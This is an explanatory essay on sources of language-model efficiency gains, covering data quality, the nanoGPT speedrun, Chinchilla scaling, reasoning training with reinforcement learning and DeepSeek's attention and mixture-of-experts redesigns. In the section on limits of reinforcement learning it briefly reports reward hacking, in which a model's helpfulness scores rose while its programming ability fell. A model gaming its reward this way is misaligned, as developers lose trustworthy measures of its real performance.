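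Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, even though Millidge considers their architectures and training setups practically identical. Millidge attributes the difference to Qwen3's training set, which is bigger and more closely matches what people test, with large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably knows more about things nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. Millidge also points to the money involved in data labelling, where Scale AI and Surge AI each earn around $1 billion.

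The Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate data quality, since training a model of a given size on more text also takes more compute. But it helps explain why Patel and Han give data a large role while Gundlach and colleagues give most of the credit to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues measure how well a model predicts a fixed kind of text. Training on exam-style questions may barely improve that prediction while raising exam scores a lot. One of Gundlach's coauthors, replying to a discussion of Millidge's essay, said that many specific innovations cause many specific differences in ability, which are hard to add up in the same units.

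Even the GPT-2 era offers mixed support for the data argument. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, using fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text. The original training used an estimated 100 billion. Part of this apparent three- to fourfold gain probably came from how developers used the data rather than from its quality. Gundlach points out that OpenAI probably reached its total by repeating a small corpus about ten times, so a larger corpus of the same quality would already have helped. Gundlach estimates the gain from quality alone at roughly 2–4× over the period.

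Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* applies the data argument to breakthroughs as well. AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, used ImageNet, a database of labelled pictures, on a large scale. Transformers let models learn from the text of the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) let them learn from people's judgments of their answers, and reasoning models learn from programs that check answers. The essay suggests that without Transformers, developers might have found another network that could learn from the web.

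The xLSTM results make that plausible for redesigned recurrent networks, but much less so for the classic LSTM. In several of these cases, the data also existed before the method. The web was full of text long before 2017, but developers lacked a practical way to train on so much of it. The new method and the new source of data depended on each other, so there is little reason to call either one the real cause.

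Freethink also cites a team that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a newer kind of recurrent network, until it matched a Transformer trained on the same data. According to the essay, this hints that each dataset limits how much any model can learn from it. But similar performance from two designs is weak evidence of such a limit, and in Patel and Han's experiment, better recipes generally did raise scores on an unchanged corpus.

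### Dividing up a 600-fold fall in cost

A simple split between models and data leaves out much of what developers do. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes divides it into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimizers, tokenizers | Under 10× since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself |
| Longer contexts | Attention variants that need less memory | Important, but no figure |
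| Optimization for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, with a firm ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, filtering, distillation | Important, but no general figure |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | RLHF, reasoning, images, tools | None |

The first estimate combines about 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for the small components that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and a guess of 2× for everything they left out. A commenter objected that the ablations covered only six of more than 40 such innovations. Gundlach replied that many of the others fell outside the study's period, which ended in mid-2023. The guess of 2× is therefore the weakest part of the estimate.

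Hardware optimization is easy to count twice because its gains also appear as growth in compute. The same commenter listed the share of a chip's theoretical speed that large training runs achieved. The share was 30% for one 2019 system and between 38% and 55% for several runs in 2022 and 2024. That small rise took hard engineering work, because chips in larger clusters lose more time communicating with one another. Outsiders mainly see the growth in compute that this work made possible.

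Byrnes tested the categories on nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source project for training language models cheaply. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's score on a collection of 22 tests after about three hours on one eight-GPU machine, for about $73, roughly a 600-fold reduction in cost over seven years.

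Byrnes suggests that the 600× total might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the core learning algorithm, 2.5× from optimization and 8× from better data. Many other divisions would give the same total. For example, Gundlach estimates that computation became 10 or 11 times cheaper between 2019 and 2024 alone. Using 10× instead of 6× for hardware would leave 60× for everything else, compared with Byrnes's 100×.

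### The nanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun shows in much more detail how refinements accumulate. Contestants race to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, using eight H100 GPUs. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speedup, or an average cut of just over 4% per record.

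METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sorted the records by how difficult and how original their ideas were (METR, 2026). Shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting a setting or adapting a known technique, produced about 21× of the speedup, and deeper ideas produced roughly 1.5×. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7×, adapted techniques 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6×. Early contestants were largely catching up with published research, but a third of the later records were inventions.

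Gundlach found that architectural changes contributed more to the speedup than any other category. They were mostly adjustments such as different activation functions and new connections between layers.

Progress was uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the speedrun record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, when contestants had already applied many optimizations, and then fell by a fifth in three months.

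*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the contest's records since January 2025. Over more than 70 entries, the record fell to 67.6 seconds, and no single entry cut the time by more than about 8%. An entry that combined several changes then cut it to 39.9 seconds. In October 2026, Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds with one new technique. That was a larger proportional reduction than all the previous records since January 2025 combined, and on a logarithmic scale it accounts for about 30% of the contest's speedup since 2024.

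The technique uses the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists which tokens follow each short sequence, or n-gram. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation, which a model without hints predicts badly, become almost perfectly predictable because the table contains them. However, most of the improvement comes from ordinary phrases.

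This leap is hard to place in one category. The hints change the network's calculation, which makes them architectural, but they also give the model access to far more text than it could train on in a few seconds. A frontier model would probably benefit much less, since it has already seen common phrases many times. Hints about rare passages might still help, because models seldom memorize text that appears only once in training.

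AI systems can now do some of this refinement. METR counted four records credited partly to AI agents, all based on fairly shallow ideas, though not clearly shallower than recent human ones. In a separate contest to reduce training steps, human entrants had cut the count from 3,290 to 2,600. Prime Intellect reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after nearly nine days of work, achieving 82% of the human entrants' reduction. Data selection may be possible to automate too, since an AI system can filter a corpus in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version that produces the best model.

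### From the speedrun to large models

Many of the speedrun's refinements also work in somewhat larger models. Karpathy took many of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun. Gundlach found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, slightly larger in the smaller model. But 1.5 billion parameters is small by frontier standards, and Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has warned that some of its tricks are unlikely to scale.

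Muon, an optimizer that first appeared in the contest's third record, has spread furthest. A few directions often dominate an ordinary update to one of the network's matrices. Muon uses a short series of matrix multiplications to make the update about equally strong in every direction, so that the network also learns along the weaker ones. METR classes it as a breakthrough and notes that the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it. DeepSeek later used it for DeepSeek-V4. Muon's inventors, whom Freethink describes as "a ragtag group of internet fanatics", developed this frontier-scale training method with very little compute.

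A commenter on Byrnes's essay puts Muon's gain at about 2×, similar to AdamW's gain over SGD. The commenter adds that Kimi K2's developers combined Muon with QK-Clip, a safeguard that limits attention scores, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss. Their choice of Muon for such an expensive run is good evidence that it remains useful at scale, but it doesn't show how large the gain is, since even a 1.2× saving would be worthwhile on such a run.

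Experiments on older optimizers suggest that such gains stay roughly constant as compute grows. When Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of increasing size with AdamW and with SGD, the two error curves fell at nearly the same rate. If Muon behaves similarly, it would save a large developer more compute in absolute terms than a small one, but about the same proportion. However, the experiments used very small models and did not include Muon.

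## Chinchilla scaling and reasoning models: leaps without a new architecture

Two large gains since 2020 came without changes to the Transformer's design. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, found that developers were training models on too little text for their size. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Both gains came from changes in how models were trained, although o1 also uses more compute on each answer.

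### Dividing compute between size and text

With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. For each token, a Transformer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly this much compute:

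C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. It estimated that the best model size N grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of training data D as C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer with ten times the compute should then train a model more than five times larger on less than twice as much text. Developers broadly followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and several larger models were all trained on about 300 billion tokens.

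Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the irreducible error, the second is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited training text.

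Because compute depends on the product of N and D, adding 1% more parameters takes as much extra compute as adding 1% more text. At the best split, both additions lower the loss equally; otherwise, the developer could lower it further by shifting compute from one to the other. Solving for that split gives exponents of about 0.45 for size and 0.55 for text. Two other analyses of the same experiments gave almost exactly 0.5 for each. One of them used models of many sizes trained at nine fixed compute budgets and identified the best size for each budget.

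With exponents of 0.5, ten times the compute means a model 3.2 times larger, trained on 3.2 times as much text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the ratio of text to model size then stays constant. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this constant ratio. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other groups have replicated the finding that model size and text should grow at about the same rate.

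### Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. The error and loss rows below show the results of applying their formula to the two models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
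| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Error from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Error from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

By the Chinchilla paper's scaling formula, a shortage of training text accounted for over 80% of Gopher's reducible error, so a smaller model would have lost little accuracy from its size and left compute for more text. The difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is small, but by the same formula, a model with about 16 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens would have matched Gopher with a quarter of its compute.

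On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four. Its overall score was also above the 63.4% that professional forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023, more than a year later. Chinchilla was four times smaller than Gopher, so it also took less compute to run.

Chinchilla also used the AdamW optimizer instead of Adam, a slightly different tokenizer and a somewhat different mix of texts. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the change of optimizer helped in smaller models. More training text also raises the chance that it included some test material. These differences may explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it. In a separate test at 10^21 FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat one with 4.7 billion, the size that Kaplan's rule recommended.

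Chinchilla had the same design as Gopher and the same number of layers, 80, but each layer was half as wide, so it did less computation per token. A developer with enough text and compute could have trained it in 2020 without inventing anything.

### Why the mistake lasted two years

Part of the error came from the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team used the same schedule length for all its models. A model partway through a schedule still has a high learning rate, so its loss is worse than if the schedule had ended there. Using these intermediate losses made short training runs look less effective than they are. At small budgets, this put larger models at a disadvantage because they train on less text. The effect shrank at larger budgets, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with budget than it does.

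Kaplan's models were also small, many of them under 100 million parameters. Later studies cited by Gundlach and colleagues found two further causes. Kaplan left some parameters out of the count and used a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much extra compute the mistake required at each scale. Assuming the Chinchilla loss formula is correct, they compared the compute needed to reach the same loss with Kaplan's split and with the best split. Their equation gives a gain from switching of about 1.5× at 10^17 FLOP, 1.0× at 10^19 and 1.8× at 10^21. The gain reaches 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their budget for 2023, and about 7× at 10^23. The two rules recommend nearly the same model around 10^19 FLOP and increasingly different models above it.

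So a team working at 10^19 FLOP would have seen nothing wrong. To notice the problem, researchers had to train many models at much larger budgets, and each model needed its own learning-rate schedule because results from the middle of a run were misleading. The largest of Hoffmann and colleagues' nine budgets was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and each run at that budget used about 1/200 as much compute as Gopher. These numbers fit Byrnes's argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the field found the error fairly soon after it began to matter. The amount of compute required also helps explain why a frontier lab made the discovery.

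The 3.7× figure holds only if developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, and they didn't. At Gopher's budget, Gundlach and colleagues' version of the rule calls for about 800 billion parameters and only 120 billion tokens. Their equation gives a waste of 14× for that choice, whereas Gopher wasted about 4×. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers followed, so the historical gain is uncertain.

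The gain was also a one-time correction, since a developer who already splits compute well can't gain more efficiency this way. Developers have since deliberately moved away from the 20-to-1 ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on far more text than the rule suggests because small models are cheaper to run. This wastes some training compute but can save more later if many people use the model.

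### Learning from answers that a program can check

For o1, OpenAI changed the training that follows pretraining. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its final answer. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI gave few details of the method and hid the raw chains of thought from users.

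Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model and explained how it worked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, an existing pretrained network that had not learned to follow instructions. DeepSeek then trained it with reinforcement learning alone, without giving it any worked solutions to imitate.

In each training step, the model receives 32 questions and writes 16 attempts at each. The prompt includes an instruction to reason before answering. A program then checks each answer, either by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running code on test cases. The model gets a reward for correct answers and for using the requested format, but the program doesn't evaluate the reasoning.

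The training method, called GRPO, turns these rewards into a score for each attempt by comparing it with the other attempts at the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes every token in the correct attempts somewhat more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. Limits on the size of each update keep the model from changing too abruptly. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs questions the model can already solve some of the time.

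Attempts in which the model breaks a problem into parts, checks its work or tries a second approach more often end in correct answers, so training reinforces those habits. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer, even though this procedure doesn't reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

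After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens. The score and the typical length both jumped afterward. A sudden improvement can come from changing one setting as well as from a new idea.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected responses. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

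### Extra compute for each answer

A Transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a model can apply more computation to a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps than by answering immediately. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token. At about two operations per parameter, it needs about 4 × 10^13 operations for a 500-token answer and 7 × 10^14 for a 10,000-token one. Each new token can also draw on the earlier steps through attention, so the text serves as working memory.

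Another way to use extra compute is to generate many answers and choose among them. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem, o1's score rose from 74% to 83%. Choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. In *DeepSeek-R1*, voting over 64 answers raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

These methods work with ordinary language models too, but reinforcement learning makes long answers more useful. Without it, a model may ramble or repeat an early mistake.

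### An estimated tenfold gain

Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to express this shift as a compute-equivalent gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much compute a conventional model would need to match o1, then divided that by the estimated compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The gain was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Estimates across three benchmarks and several pairs of models ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×.

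Ho and Berg used two Anthropic models to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of extra computation at answer time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without "extended thinking", and they assumed that it is basically Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. On that assumption, they found that the training and the extended thinking contributed about equally. Since the two effects multiply, each would be worth about 3×.

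The gain makes every answer more expensive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. An actual tenfold increase in pretraining compute would be a one-time expense, whereas this cost recurs with each use. The cost has not stayed prohibitive, because running models keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, one or two years of falling prices would offset a 10- to 20-fold increase in tokens.

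The estimate of 10× is rough. OpenAI has not published the training compute of these models, and Ho and Berg had to guess which conventional model each reasoning model was built on. An S-shaped curve also flattens near the top, where a few extra points on a benchmark correspond to a huge difference in compute. Progress in pretraining during the same years may have made the curve too steep, which would make the estimate too low.

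Ho and Berg suggest that the gain was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That comparison is shaky because the Transformer estimates mostly measure text prediction, not benchmark scores. The size of the gain also depends on the task. About 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and a test of creative writing showed very little. OpenAI's evaluators did not prefer o1-preview, the early release of o1, to GPT-4o on some language tasks.

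DeepSeek's results offer a cleaner comparison, since R1 and the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3 share a base network.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (share of human programmers beaten) | 58.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
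| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The AIME score doubled without a change of architecture. The gain in software repair was small, which DeepSeek attributes to slow tests that limited reinforcement learning on such tasks. If anything, the table understates the effect of the method because, as Ho and Berg point out, DeepSeek-V3 had learned partly from the outputs of an earlier reasoning model.

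### How fast the method spread

DeepSeek estimated that the final training of R1-Zero and R1, including creating the training examples, cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This figure leaves out the base model and earlier experiments, so building R1 from scratch would have cost more. But a developer who already had a strong base model could add reasoning cheaply.

OpenAI's announcement probably helped by showing competitors that reinforcement learning worked at scale and that scores kept rising with more of it. But DeepSeek also drew on its own work, since its researchers had developed GRPO. They warned that some web pages in the base model's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have learned from those models indirectly.

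DeepSeek then made the ability available to developers who could not run reinforcement learning on a large model. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced during R1's development, to train six existing models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. These distilled models reasoned better than the originals. Reasoning training also spread to models that use tools or control robots. According to *Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, transformed the industry*, OpenAI's o4-mini gained more than three points on a difficult test covering 100 domains when it could use tools, and reasoning training raised a robot-control model's performance by about 8%.

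This case doesn't fit either half of the common picture well. A large lab made the leap, but it did so by changing the training recipe rather than the architecture. Within months, a smaller developer matched the lab's performance on mathematics and published the details that the lab had withheld.

### Whether progress sped up after 2024

If reasoning training was a major advance, frontier models should have started improving faster. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, suggests they did. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete half the time. It also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

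The index's estimated break comes five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, which is a slight problem for the explanation. The date is imprecise because there are so few leading models, and a commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests that a break in mid-2024 would fit about as well. Better data cleaning is another possible cause raised in the same discussion. Epoch AI warns that index values from before 2023 are very uncertain, which makes the earlier slope less reliable.

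According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But labs probably put their best data and most of their effort into reasoning models. If so, the gap overstates the effect of reasoning, and we can't infer from the slower trend how fast conventional models would have improved with full support.

The evidence is strongest for mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several of the four measures it tested, but cautions that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much.

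The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which analyzes the same index, reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024. A new leader typically lasted about seven weeks. Although progress was faster, the steps between leaders were smaller than in the GPT-4 period. Reasoning training looks like one large change in method followed by many refinements.

### The limits of scaling reinforcement learning

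OpenAI reported that o1's AIME score rose smoothly with the logarithm of compute, both in training and at answer time. Each equal gain therefore requires multiplying the compute by the same factor, so further gains require a lot more compute unless the starting budget is small.

Ho and Berg think that the early reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their base models. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 5% of total training compute. Increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 45%, but another tenfold increase multiplies the total by about four. A lab can therefore scale up a new training stage very quickly for a while, but eventually that stage can grow only about as fast as total compute. Some of the acceleration since 2024 could come from this temporary phase.

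The learning signal also becomes scarcer in some ways. Pretraining gives the model feedback on every token, whereas a reasoning attempt of thousands of tokens gets little feedback beyond whether the answer was right. As the model improves, it also stops learning from easy questions. R1-Zero quickly reached 90–95% on the three easier levels of a mathematics benchmark and made its later gains on the harder ones, rising from about 55% to 90% on the hardest. Continued progress requires harder questions with reliable answers.

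For many tasks, no program can judge whether a response is good. DeepSeek used a second model to judge helpfulness and found that long training on its scores led to reward hacking, in which the scores rose while performance on programming problems fell. It therefore used the helpfulness reward only in the last 400 steps of R1's training.

OpenAI nonetheless kept moving resources in this direction. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page says that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training (all training after pretraining) on a smaller model. Outsiders can't yet tell how the returns have changed since. Epoch AI noted in 2026 that developers publish too little about their post-training compute to establish a trend.

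### Whether these were step-changes

Chinchilla is a borderline case. Its gain of around 4× is well above the 2× of a typical refinement but far below the Transformer's estimated gain at the same scale. It was better than Gopher at nearly everything but did not introduce a new kind of ability.

Reasoning training has a stronger claim to being a leap. A 10× gain is large by any of the estimates so far, and AIME scores rose from 12% for GPT-4o to 74% for o1 within one year, with little extra training compute. Some caution is necessary because long problems exaggerate steady improvement, R1-Zero learned over thousands of small updates, and an intermediate model, o1-preview, scored about 45% on AIME. But the rise is still far outside what refinement normally produces.

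Reasoning training, which Gundlach and colleagues left out of their study, is the best counterexample to their suggestion that future progress may depend on new architectures. The next large gain could also come without a successor to the Transformer, and anyone watching only for a successor could miss it.

Architecture still mattered indirectly. R1 writes thousands of tokens and has to refer back to them, which would be difficult for a classic LSTM with its fixed-size state. The reinforcement learning also depended on a base model good enough to solve some problems by chance, and the Transformer had made such models affordable to train. Attention also needs more compute as answers get longer, so developers who rely on reasoning have a practical reason to redesign it.

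## DeepSeek: a smaller developer redesigns the Transformer part by part

DeepSeek has changed the Transformer's design repeatedly since 2024. V2 reduced the data attention stores about each earlier token, V3.2 limited attention to a selection of earlier tokens for each token, and V4 compressed the stored text. Most of these changes reduce the computation attention needs for long texts and long answers. DeepSeek has far less compute than the frontier labs, so in the common view it should leave such redesigns to them.

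DeepSeek replaces some components of the Transformer and keeps the rest, which does not amount to a new architecture on the Transformer's scale. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that the V4 models "retain the Transformer".

### Storing less about each token

When a Transformer generates a new token, it uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. It stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token and takes up fast memory on the chip, which limits how long a text can be and how many users one chip can serve.

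Attention runs as many parallel copies, called heads, each with its own keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, and each key and each value contains 128 numbers. Ordinary attention would store 128 × (128 + 128) = 32,768 numbers per token in each of the 61 layers. At two bytes per number, all the layers together would take 4 megabytes per token.

Multi-head latent attention, introduced in V2, instead compresses each token's vector into a "latent" vector c of 512 numbers and stores only that. Each head has a matrix U that could turn c back into a key. The network can skip this step, because for any query q

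q · (Uc) = (Uᵀq) · c

A head therefore transforms its query once and compares the result directly with every stored c. For the values, it averages the stored vectors and then applies a second matrix to the average.

Rotary position encoding prevents the shortcut because it inserts a different rotation for each pair of positions. V2 and V3 therefore store an extra 64-number key that encodes position and is shared by all heads. This brings the stored total to 576 numbers instead of 32,768, a 57-fold reduction, but all 128 heads have to draw on the same 512 numbers for everything except position.

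### Many small experts

DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts layers use many small experts rather than a few large ones. In V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, each layer has one shared expert that every token uses and 384 routed experts, from which the router picks six for each token.

Smaller experts give the router more combinations to choose from. With 16 experts and two active, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four smaller ones and activating eight of the 64 takes the same compute but allows about 4.4 billion combinations.

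Nearly all of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters are in its experts. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 numbers, or 66 million parameters. The 385 experts in each of the 61 layers add up to 1.55 trillion parameters. Each token uses only seven experts per layer, or 28 billion parameters in all. Attention and the other parts bring the active total to 49 billion.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
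|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.9% |
| V3 and V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |

V4-Pro has 33 times as many total parameters as active ones, but its gain in compute efficiency could be that large only if it performed as well as a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Estimates of the gain from mixture of experts (MoE) range from 2× to 20×, and DeepSeek's recent reports don't narrow that range because they compare whole MoE models with one another. The falling share of active parameters does suggest that DeepSeek kept finding sparser models worthwhile.

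Mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers also made training less stable. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's loss to extreme values in these layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters helped, as did capping certain values inside the feed-forward layers. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why these fixes work. Problems like this are hard to foresee in small tests, so a developer who can afford few large runs takes a risk by changing the architecture.

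### Choosing which tokens to read

V3.2 added DeepSeek Sparse Attention in September 2025. A small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token for relevance:

score = Σ w_h · ReLU(q_h · k)

Here k is a short key for the earlier token, q_h is one of several short queries for the current token, and w_h is that query's weight. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, about 1.6% of a 128,000-token context.

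Ding (2026) points out in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* that the work still grows with the square of the text's length, because the indexer checks every earlier token, though each check takes less computation. The change reportedly cut the cost of training and running the model on long texts by more than half, with similar benchmark scores.

Other developers adopted the idea quickly. Zhipu AI used DeepSeek's version in GLM-5 five months later. By October 2026, Ding had counted six Chinese model families using some form of the idea, including DeepSeek's own.

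### Compressing the text in V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. Both sizes, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, accept a million tokens, and most of their layers alternate between two new kinds of attention.

Compressed sparse attention (CSA) stores one merged cache entry for every four tokens. Each merged entry is a weighted sum of the entries for eight tokens, with weights computed by the network, so neighbouring merged entries overlap. An indexer then selects the most relevant merged entries, 1,024 of them in V4-Pro, and the main attention reads only those. Each merged entry has 512 numbers and serves as both key and value for all heads.

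Heavily compressed attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the merged entries, without an indexer. This gives an HCA layer a coarse representation of the whole text, whereas a CSA layer can find particular passages. Both also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent words usually matter most.

When V4-Pro writes the next token after reading a million, each of its 128 heads needs about 1,024 multiplications to compare its query with an entry and add that entry to the average. That makes about 131,072 multiplications per entry, compared with 8,192 for the indexer.

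| Attention layer | Entries the indexer scores | Entries attention reads | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10^11 |
| CSA | 250,000 | 1,152 | 2.2 × 10^9 |
| HCA | 0 | 7,940 | 1.0 × 10^9 |

By this count, CSA needs about 60 times fewer multiplications than full attention, and HCA about 125 times fewer. The indexer accounts for more than 90% of the multiplications that remain in a CSA layer, although it uses low-precision arithmetic, which takes less compute.

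The memory calculation is similar. A merged entry takes 576 bytes, and CSA needs another 64 bytes for the indexer's key. Divided by the number of tokens each entry covers, that is 160 bytes per token in a CSA layer and 4.5 bytes in an HCA layer. With about 30 layers of each kind, V4-Pro stores roughly 5 kilobytes per token, or 5 gigabytes for a million tokens. This agrees with DeepSeek's statement that the V4 cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common attention design.

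With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs, even though it uses more parameters. V4-Flash needs 10% of the operations and 7% of the cache.

### Hyper-connections

V4 also changes how layers connect. In an ordinary Transformer, each block adds its output to its input, giving x + F(x). This residual connection lets information pass through the whole network without every block having to reproduce it. Other researchers had proposed hyper-connections, which widen this single path into several parallel streams. V4 uses four:

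X_next = B·X + C·F(A·X)

Here, A combines the four streams into one input for the block F, C distributes the block's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. The block stays the same size, so the extra computation is small.

When DeepSeek stacked many of these layers, training often became unstable. The signal passes through a new B at every block, so small distortions can build up. If each B enlarged the signal by 5%, the signal would grow about 350-fold over 120 blocks.

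Manifold-constrained hyper-connections prevent this by requiring that B contain no negative numbers and that every row and column add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. If two streams hold 10 and 2 and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the new values are 7.6 and 4.4, and the total is still 12. Multiplying two such matrices gives a matrix with the same properties, so the constraint holds at any depth. To obtain B, the network makes its raw values positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

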